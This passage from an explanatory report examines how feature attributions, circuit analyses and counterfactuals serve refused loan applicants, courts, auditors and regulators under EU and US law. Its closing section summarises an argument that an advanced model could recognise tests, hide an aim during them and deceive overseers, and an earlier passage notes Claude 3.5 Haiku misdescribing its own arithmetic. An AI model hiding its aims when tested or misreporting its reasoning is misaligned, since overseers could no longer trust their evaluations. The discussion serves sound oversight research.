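One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it more than on the apple. Researchers then found neurons that responded to both pictures of a thing and its written name, which explained the mistake and made it possible to predict others. Kästner and Crook argue that nobody would have foreseen this behaviour from ordinary reliability testing, and that nobody can test every possible image.

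The loan networks support part of this argument. Suppose the bank replaces its yes/no inputs with severity ratings from 0 to 1 and refuses anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant rated 0.4 on both problems scores 0.8 in Network A, which adds the ratings, and 0.4 in Network B, which effectively takes the larger one, so Network A refuses the loan and Network B approves it. No test on the original yes/no applications could have revealed this difference, but anyone who knew the two mechanisms could have predicted it. A test on applications with severity ratings would also have revealed it if someone had thought to run it, and knowing the mechanism is most useful when it helps people decide which tests to run.

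Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this kind of research takes more time and labour than applying a single method. The evidence so far suggests that a lot of work is needed, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and several circuits can pass the same tests.

It is also unclear what makes one explanation fuller than another. Geiger and colleagues point out that developers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have every connection strength and can calculate every unit's activity. This complete record gives people very little understanding. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and whether the omissions matter depends on the question it is meant to answer.

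Every decision, feature weight and counterfactual for Network B can be worked out from its full equations, so in that sense the complete mechanism contains the other explanations. But published circuits are partial, and many cover only one prompt. A circuit for the applicant with both problems might include only M, h₁ and the output, because h₂ was inactive. It would pass an ablation test and reproduce this refusal exactly. But it would also imply that clearing the missed payment would get the applicant the loan, and running the network once with M set to 0 would show that this is false.

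## What a person affected by a decision needs to know

A person refused a loan can use an explanation to check the data the bank used, contest the decision, or learn what would change it. Neither a list of feature weights nor a circuit fully meets any of these needs, and European and US law mostly requires a plainer explanation than either.

### Checking the data

An applicant with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and five years at the same address scored 20 points on the bank's scorecard and needed 35 to get the loan. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, the applicant would have scored 40 and got the loan.

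The applicant has to see the record to find this mistake. A weight of −20 for missed payments would help them decide where to look first, but the weight drops to zero if the baseline is a typical refused applicant. Someone who checked only the items with large weights would then miss the error that led to the refusal.

An engineer could learn from a circuit that a unit for missed payments was active, and therefore that the model had received a record of a missed payment. The engineer would need other evidence to know whether the record was true, because a network does the same computation on a false entry as on a true one.

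### Contesting the decision

An applicant might argue that the data are wrong, that the bank used a factor it should not have, that it did not follow its own stated rule, or that the case has circumstances the model's inputs do not include.

Feature weights can support some of these arguments, for instance by showing that a bank uses postcode after claiming to ignore it. But an applicant normally gets the weights from the bank and cannot recompute them.

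A circuit explanation might support a different challenge to the decision. If the network combined a missed payment and a modest income into an "overstretched" signal, an applicant who missed the payment because of a bank transfer error could argue that the signal was wrong in this case. The argument works only if "overstretched" accurately describes the signal, and such labels often need correcting after further tests. Few applicants could work out this argument from a circuit diagram.

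People can dispute a decision more easily when the rule behind it is stated plainly. If the bank tells an applicant that it refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debt, the applicant can show that the payment recorded as missed arrived on time and that the debt is smaller than the bank thinks.

### Learning what would change the result

Researchers use the word recourse for a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within their control. The usual starting point is a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues gave a formula for finding one. It searches for an altered application x\* that minimises

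λ (f(x\*) − y\*)² + d(x, x\*),

where y\* is the desired output and d is the distance between the real application and the altered one. Raising λ forces the model's output closer to the desired one. Their preferred distance divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adds up the results. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary widely.

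The refused applicant needs 15 more points. Suppose time at an address typically varies by four years, and income by either £10,000 or £5,000.

| Change | Points gained | Distance if income varies by £10,000 | Distance if income varies by £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | 15 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Eight more years at the address | 16 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| £5,000 more income and five more years | 15 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

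The scorecard is the same in both cases, but the closest of these changes is a higher income in one and a longer stay in the other. A "closest" counterfactual, like a feature weight, depends on a choice that the applicant seldom sees.

In this example, waiting is better advice than either, because the scorecard counts only missed payments from the past year. If the applicant missed no more payments, the same income and address would score at least 40 within a year. A search that treats "no missed payments" as impossible would overlook this option.

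A counterfactual also describes the model that made the decision, and that model may change before the applicant applies again. If the bank retrains it or raises its threshold, an applicant could do exactly what the bank suggested and be refused again. The bank could prevent this by promising to honour the suggestion for a fixed period.

Feature weights are a poor guide to recourse, as the impossibility theorem showed. A circuit that covers only the active parts of a network, like the one for Network B, is also a poor guide. To be sure whether a change would alter the decision, someone would have to run the model on the changed application, which requires neither explanation.

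### A €10 phone contract

In the leading European case on what firms must explain, an Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, known in the proceedings as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK then complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrets. It had already sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached its prediction about her.

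That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had provided nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
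- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this.

CK had good reason to want verification, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to a refusal. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to know.

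### The right to an explanation

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result (paragraph 58). The main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view about an automated decision and contest it. The Court said they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

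The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard on its own, and neither does a detailed description of every step (paragraph 59). A firm must explain even a complex system, and the person must at least be able to understand which of their data the firm used (paragraph 61).

For assessments like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62), which is close to a counterfactual. The Court presented this as one possibility for the Vienna court to consider, so it did not require counterfactuals or declare them sufficient in every case.

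The Court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to access the data. Access, which another part of the same article grants, lets people check that their data are correct and ask for corrections or deletion. The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed the conflict between CK's good score and the refusal she received, the company would have to explain how it reached the result that was actually used.

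A firm that claims information is a trade secret must still give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

These rights cover decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the firm that receives the score relies heavily on it. A scoring company can therefore owe someone an explanation even when another firm refused the contract.

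### What the judgment implies for weights and circuits

The Court did not discuss feature attribution or circuits, so applying its judgment to them is a matter of inference.

A list of weights is concise and could help a person see which data the firm used, as long as the method gives no weight to data the model ignores. Conditional Shapley values can give weight to such data.

A bare list would probably not be enough, however. Dun & Bradstreet seems to have used "equal weighting" to describe its own formula, not the result of a feature attribution. But an applicant told only that a missed payment and high debt each had a weight of 0.5 would be in much the same position as CK. They would know that both counted equally, but not whether either one alone would have been enough for a refusal. A firm that relies on weights would need to add at least the baseline, the score required and the effect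 of changing the data.

The phrase "actually applied" seems to call for a mechanism, which is what a circuit is meant to describe. But a full attribution graph can have hundreds of items, and it looks much like the detailed description of every step that the Court found insufficient. A shorter diagram would be easier to read, but the firm would have to show that its omissions didn't change the account of the procedure. Two analysts might also produce different diagrams.

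A firm could make better use of a circuit by turning it into one checkable sentence, such as "the model refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debt". For a model this small, a few test runs would produce the same sentence, so a circuit is more useful for a large model. If the details are secret, the firm could give them to the court and the plain sentence to the customer.

The Court's suggestion in paragraph 62 fits counterfactuals better than weights or circuits. One counterfactual may be too little, because the Court referred to the extent to which changed data would alter the result. For the scorecard, a short table of several changes and their effects seems closer to that wording than a single statement that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

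Counterfactuals alone may also fail to show how a firm used the data. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as explaining both which data the firm used and how it used them. Paragraph 61 of the judgment requires a description of the procedure and principles, but it mentions only which data were used, not how. The press release isn't binding, but a cautious firm would probably give the customer a short statement of the rule as well as examples of what would have changed the result.

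### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second European right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a firm or public body bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects, or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

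Article 86 covers systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness, but it excludes those for critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right discussed above covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 may matter most when a person uses a model's output but makes the final choice.

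Feature weights could help identify the "main elements" in the model's part of the decision. But neither weights nor a circuit would describe the system's role in the procedure, because that information isn't inside the model. If a loan officer saw the score, read the application and then refused the loan, the applicant would need to know how much the officer relied on the score and whether the officer could have overruled it.

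It is unclear whether Article 86 already has any practical effect. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

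Article 86 is outside the part of the AI Act that the EU postponed, so it keeps the general starting date, which an unofficial online edition gives as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part.

On one reading, applicants have had the right since August, because the amendment did not postpone Article 86 and anyone can check whether a use is on the list. On the other, no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not apply to any system yet.

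The transitional rule in Article 111(2) makes the later date more plausible. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes firms that use a system, such as banks. If this reading is right, a bank with a credit model in service today has no duty under Article 86 now, and might never have one if it doesn't significantly change the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

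Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) interprets the transitional rule the same way. It adds that, according to the amendment's introductory text, the test applies to each type and model of system.

Official guidance has not settled the question. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the duties is still to come. A notice from Malta's data protection authority, IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), also describes them as interpreting the classification rules, with practical examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists August 2026 for general application and December 2027 for the Annex III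 requirements, but has no separate entry for Article 86. For now, someone refused credit by an automated system has a much firmer claim under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule and an official commentary on it.

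The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses the application, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, so "you scored 20 and needed 35" would not satisfy the rule.

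The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons in the notice to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with repaying a loan is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.

If a computer scores a loan application and a person then reviews it, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring but fails the review should get reasons from the review, even if both stages considered the same factors. If the score is inconclusive and the reviewer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

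The notice can still be very brief, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, though this judgement does not come from an experiment with readers.

A notice that lists factors such as "income" helps applicants decide which data to check. It is much less useful for recourse, because applicants cannot learn from it how much more income would have been enough.

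### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on these notices that the regulator withdrew on 12 May 2025. One, from 2022, held that the complexity of an algorithm used for credit decisions did not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The other (CFPB, 2023) held that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from a standard checklist if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough.

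The withdrawal removed only the regulator's explanation of the duty. Regulation B still requires a lender to give specific principal reasons, and its commentary still requires those reasons to match the factors the lender used. Neither makes an exception for complex models.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also left the section on notices unchanged, but it removed one basis for contesting a refusal. Before the rule took effect (on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*), Regulation B recognised claims that a neutral-looking factor had an unjustified and disproportionate effect on a protected group. It now does so only if the lender designed or applied the factor as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people in such a group. An applicant may therefore learn that a factor counted against them but have fewer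 ways to challenge it.

### How the comparison group can change the main reason

Regulation B doesn't prescribe one way to choose the principal reasons. For credit scores, the CFPB says a lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

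The two methods can rank the reasons for the same decision differently. Suppose a lender adds points for income and payment history, and the pass mark is 75. An applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history, for a total of 50.

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | **15** | 30 | 10 |
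| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | **20** |

The applicant's biggest problem is income if they are compared with people who barely passed, but payment history if they are compared with all applicants. Both answers are correct, and the lender could defend either.

If the notice lists both factors, the difference may not matter much. But if a score has ten factors and the lender reports four, the comparison group can determine which four the applicant sees. The commentary doesn't require the lender to disclose which group it used.

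For a score that adds up points, these shortfalls are feature weights with the sign reversed, so a shortfall of 15 is a weight of −15. The comparison group is the baseline. The commentary therefore accepts a form of feature attribution with a choice of two baselines, although it doesn't use those terms.

When factors interact, there are no separate points to compare, so it is less clear what a lender should do. Marginal Shapley values calculated against one of the two groups seem a natural extension, but they aren't mentioned in the commentary. Conditional Shapley values would be risky, because they could attribute a refusal to a factor that the model never scored. A circuit alone would not identify the principal reasons, because it could leave out a factor that was enough by itself for a refusal, such as the debt in Network B.

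### Experiments with human readers

Laws that require an explanation are based on the assumption that people can use it. Experiments with human readers have had mixed results on whether they can, and the best-known experiments are several years old.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) studied 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight input features, and some participants could see how it combined them. People who saw how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. It also didn't lead them to follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them.

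Explanations can also make people trust a model when they shouldn't. Bansal and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) tested this on three tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations gave no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

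In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether five types of explanation helped people predict a model's output on new inputs. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, which is encouraging for a loan applicant. However, people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they were helped.

People can also prefer counterfactual explanations without learning more from them. In 2022, Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy compared with no explanation, but no more than explanations that stated the cause of a decision. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. They also understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about quantities, so "no missed payments" might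 be easier to grasp than "£15,000 more income".

None of these experiments tested circuits, so they don't directly show whether a refused applicant could use one. The apartment study is a reason for caution, because its eight-feature model was far simpler than an attribution graph. The participants were also not contesting decisions about their own lives. Someone who had just been refused a loan might study an explanation more carefully, or might be too upset to take it in.

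A better test would give people an explanation of a loan refusal with a planted error, then measure whether they found the error, wrote a relevant objection or chose a change that would have led to approval. Asking whether they liked the explanation would not be enough.

### Users of AI assistants

Someone who asks an AI assistant a question usually has to decide whether to rely on the answer. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice to give before moving out. The assistant answers "two months" and cites clause 7.

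The tenant can read clause 7 and see whether it supports the answer, without knowing anything about the model. This addresses the tenant's main concern even if the model reached the answer some other way. But a citation is useful only if it is accurate. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Current systems may do much better, but a citation still doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence.

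Even an accurate citation doesn't prove that the assistant used the passage. It might have answered from general knowledge about leases and found clause 7 afterwards. To test this, someone could delete the clause and see whether the answer changes. *ContextCite*, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes different combinations of passages, measures how likely the model is to give the original answer each time, and fits a linear model to the results. This is feature attribution in the style of LIME, with passages as the input features.

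Feature attribution that works by deleting parts of the input can miss text that an assistant relied on. If a tenant asks how much notice to give, and clauses 7 and 12 of the lease both require two months, deleting either clause alone may not change the answer. Knowing that both clauses support the answer would help the tenant more than seeing how the method divided credit between them.

Tracing the model's internal steps could also show, for example, whether it recalled a general rule or combined two clauses. But the tenant would have to trust whoever traced and labelled the steps, and the trace wouldn't show whether the lease requires two months.

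An assistant's description of its own steps cannot replace a trace of its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed two parallel paths. A user who wants to know whether 95 is correct can check the sum without either account.

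## What a regulator or auditor needs to establish

A regulator or auditor has to judge the whole system, including decisions it hasn't made yet, while a refused applicant wants to understand one decision. Regulators and auditors can answer most of their questions better with direct tests and good records than with feature weights or circuits. Financial supervisors accept feature attribution as supporting evidence, but there seems to be no public record of a regulator relying on a circuit.

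### Questions about the whole system

An auditor might first check whether the system works as documented. Suppose the bank's model is documented as refusing anyone with a missed payment or high debt. The auditor could run 10,000 randomly chosen past applications through the model and count the decisions that break this rule. If there are none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases, because a higher rate would produce at least one violation in at least 95% of such samples. This result applies only to applications like those in the sample. Barez and colleagues also warn that a test loses much of its value if the test cases were in the model's training data.

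The auditor may also need to know whether the model uses a forbidden factor. If the factor is on the application form, the auditor can change just that entry on many applications and rerun the model. This doesn't work if the model infers the factor from other facts.

A model that works today may fail when conditions change. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests testing for this with extreme conditions, rare cases and data the developer did not use in training. It also recommends monitoring performance over time and retraining when necessary. A circuit can help an auditor choose what to test, as the severity ratings showed for the two loan networks.

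Finally, a second analyst should be able to repeat the finding. This is harder for circuits than for feature weights. In Mahale's study, equally defensible analyses of one model often supported different statements. The IAIS paper recommends event logs, records of the training data and, for high-risk uses, an archive of every model the firm has deployed. Without the archive, an auditor may test a newer model than the one that made the disputed decisions.

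### A proxy that a feature list can hide

Suppose a bank calculates a refusal score as

score = 0.3 × L + g, where g = ReLU(0.1 × (F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄ + F₅)).

L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise. The five Fs are other yes/no facts, such as living in a certain district, using a prepaid phone or sending money abroad. The form has no question about ethnicity.

An applicant with a low income and all five facts scores 0.8, while a baseline applicant with none of them scores 0. An analyst can attribute the difference to the input features or to the last step of the computation.

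| By input feature | Weight | By last step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.3 | Low income | 0.3 |
| Each of the five facts | 0.1 | Internal unit g | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **0.8** | **Total** | **0.8** |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the weights on the left. These are exact because the sum inside g is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. Low income tops the list, with three times the weight of anything else. But if g tracks ethnicity, a proxy for ethnicity contributed most to this refusal, and the list splits that contribution into five small items.

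The IAIS paper warns that a neural network can learn combinations of address, job and shopping habits that closely correlate with a customer's ethnicity or gender, and that its programmers may not notice.

An auditor who finds g still needs separate evidence before calling it "ethnicity". Suppose income is unrelated to the five facts, and half of the applicants in each ethnic group have a low income. Among applicants from one ethnic minority, 80% have four of the facts and 20% have one. Among everyone else, 20% have four and 80% have one. The average of g is then 0.34 for the minority and 0.16 for everyone else.

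That shows a correlation, but g might track how recently someone moved to the country. To check, the auditor could compare people of different ethnicities who arrived at about the same time. If their values of g are similar, and recent arrivals have higher values than long-settled people of the same ethnicity, "recent arrival" is the better label. The bank might still have a discrimination problem, because its model would refuse the minority more often. In the United States, the revised Regulation B makes the lender's intent important, and a circuit can't show that intent.

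The auditor may be able to find the problem without examining the model's internals. If the bank refuses anyone who scores at least 0.5, it refuses low-income applicants who have four of the facts.

| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of low income | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average total weight of the five facts | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Share refused | 40% | 10% |

The last row requires only the bank's decisions and each applicant's ethnicity. It shows a gap, but not its cause or whether the bank can justify it. The first two rows show that the five facts account for the whole gap in average scores, so feature weights can expose the proxy if the auditor averages them by group. The auditor could confirm this by changing every application to include only one of the facts. The highest possible score would then be 0.4, and the bank would refuse nobody.

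Firms often don't record ethnicity. The IAIS paper suggests, where the law allows, collecting protected information from customers or using population data for each postcode. Postcode data give only a rough estimate of a customer's ethnicity, because people in the same postcode can differ.

Failing to find a unit like g does not clear the bank. A model that added 0.1 directly for each fact would make the same decisions and produce the same 40% and 10%, without any internal unit that represented ethnicity. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) suggest in *Interpretability as Alignment* that a regulator could use traceable circuits to confirm that a model's rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. In this example, the regulator would need data on the two groups to do that, and those data would already show the gap.

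### What the EU's technical file must contain

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Annex IV lists what the provider, usually the developer, must put in a high-risk system's technical documentation. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act as amended in July 2026, this includes:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms, with the main design choices and the reasons for them
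- what the system is designed to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned them
- the system's accuracy, both overall and for specific groups of people
- the methods used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts and other problems, with logs and signed, dated reports
- technical measures that help the firms using the system interpret its outputs.

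Annex IV mentions neither SHAP nor circuits. Its word "parameters" could mean the factors the system considers or, as engineers use it, a network's connection strengths, of which a large model can have billions. If it means the factors, feature weights averaged over many cases would be a natural way to describe their relevance. A circuit could support the description of the system's general logic, but nothing in the annex seems to require one.

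For the bank with the hidden proxy, tests for discriminatory impacts would be the most useful part of the file. Accuracy figures might not reveal the problem, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still refuse applicants from one of them more often.

The Act has two procedures for checking compliance. Under internal control, providers check their own documentation. The other procedure involves a notified body, an officially authorised independent certifier. Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 assigns credit scoring to internal control, so a bank's model may go into use without being examined by an outside expert.

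Even a notified body has limited access to the model. It can see the training and test data where relevant, ask the provider for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons. A notified body could therefore ask for Shapley values early in the process, but could usually study a circuit only as a last resort.

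The EU has postponed the duty to prepare this file until December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III of the Act.

### Guidance for American banks

Three US federal agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

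SR 26-2 covers statistical models and AI models such as a credit-scoring network. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. SR 26-2 would probably cover the report's scorecard if an analyst had estimated the points from data on past loans, but not if someone at the bank had simply chosen them.

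The guidance mentions interpretability only once, in its advice on checking whether a model's design is sound. It suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. A bank following this advice could use SHAP, a circuit explanation or neither.

SR 26-2 puts more emphasis on outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. This analysis doesn't compare refusal rates between groups, so the model with the hidden proxy could pass if its scores predicted defaults well.

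The guidance is not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its handbook on model risk. In the announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. They do not appear to have published that request by early December.

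The OCC did publish a framework on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate those systems. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements. The framework covers matters such as what a system may do, who approves its important decisions, and whether the bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant actions. A record of an agent's actions would show, for example, that it moved money between accounts, but not how its network computed that choice.

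Press reports suggest that examiners have similar priorities in practice. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks where they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending, how they oversee vendors, and whether they can shut systems down. By October, examiners also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit decisions by AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither mentions questions about a model's internal components.

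### How financial supervisors view SHAP and LIME

International advice discusses feature attribution more directly. The IAIS paper recommends that supervisors require meaningful explanations from insurers. Insurers could provide these by using only simple models, using complex models only to check and improve traditional ones, or combining complex models with tools such as Shapley values and LIME. The paper also recommends that insurers document the limits of these tools and consider a simpler model if the risks are high.

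The paper also recommends different explanations for different people. Policyholders should get a plain account, such as the main factors behind a premium. Auditors and supervisors need more technical detail, which could include how the insurer collected and processed the data, the importance of each feature, and the reasons for its technical choices.

The paper includes a sample SHAP explanation for a customer in which driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This is easy to read, but it omits the baseline and doesn't show whether each factor raised or lowered the price. For the loan applicant with all six characteristics, the same format would give 37.5% for low income and 12.5% for each of the other facts. A notice listing only the top three would leave out three of the five facts that make up the proxy.

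*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reviews this advice and national rules on models. The paper gives the authors' own views, not official policy. They consider SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals useful, but warn that the explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading and may not hold for a wider population, and that there is no agreed way to check them.

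They recommend that firms use several methods for complex models. This would help if the methods measured different things, such as weights and differences in refusal rates. Agreement between SHAP and LIME would be weaker support, because both can run the model on applicants who could not exist.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also think that regulators mostly need explanations of a model's general behaviour, while customers need explanations of single decisions. The proxy example supports this, because the pattern was visible in group averages but not in the weights for one applicant.

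Their most controversial suggestion is to let firms use a complex model that falls slightly short of the explanation standard if it performs much better than simpler ones. Firms would need safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. Where banks use such models to calculate the capital they must hold, regulators could restrict the models to certain risks or set a minimum for the calculated amount. The suggestion treats explanation as one safeguard among several, which seems reasonable when the risk is financial loss. It is harder to defend when the risk is discrimination, because a model can be accurate overall and still treat one group unfairly.

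The paper found few national rules that mentioned explainability directly. One was the OCC's 2021 handbook, which required banks with hard-to-evaluate models to decide whether the level of explainability was appropriate. The OCC withdrew that handbook seven months after the paper appeared.

### When another company owns the model

Many firms buy or rent their models. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because it came from a third party. For these models, the evidence an auditor can gather depends on what the vendor allows.

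| Evidence | What the vendor has to provide |
|---|---|
| Refusal rates by group | Nothing, if the bank has the decisions and data on the groups |
| Counterfactuals, LIME or KernelSHAP | Many runs on inputs the auditor chooses, preferably with scores and not just decisions |
| TreeSHAP | The structure of the decision trees |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, or the network itself |
| Activation patching or ablation | A way to read and change internal activity during a run |
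| Attribution graph | The same internal access, plus a replacement network or the data and computing power to train one |
| Comparison of a model before and after safety training | An earlier version of the model |

An auditor who can only send inputs to a vendor's model can still run most of the tests that would reveal the proxy in the loan example. But the vendor may update the model during the audit, which would mix results from two systems. The auditor therefore needs a fixed version, or at least a record of every change.

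The IAIS paper recommends negotiating access in advance. An insurer's contract could require information about the model's design and training data, regular independent audits, and a clear process for updates. A general right to audit might not cover the model's internal activity, so a firm that wants a circuit analysis should probably ask for access to it explicitly.

Regulators differ on what a bank should do if it can't get enough information. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan accepts validation based on the best information available. The United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still advises banks to validate the model and monitor its results.

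### Whether advanced models need internal evidence

Regulators have further worries about the most advanced AI models. Such a model might pursue an aim that it conceals during tests, or deceive the people overseeing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour can't rule this out:

1. Laws and policies increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden aims and will not escape human control.
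2. Behavioural tests record only what the model does while someone is testing it.
3. A model that hides an aim during the tests can leave the same record as a model that never had it.
4. A clean record therefore doesn't show that the aim is absent.

The argument assumes that a model can recognise tests well enough to hide its aim in all of them. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use, so the concern is realistic, though better tests could make hiding harder.

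The argument applies only to claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability, so their paper gives regulators no reason to demand a circuit from the bank.

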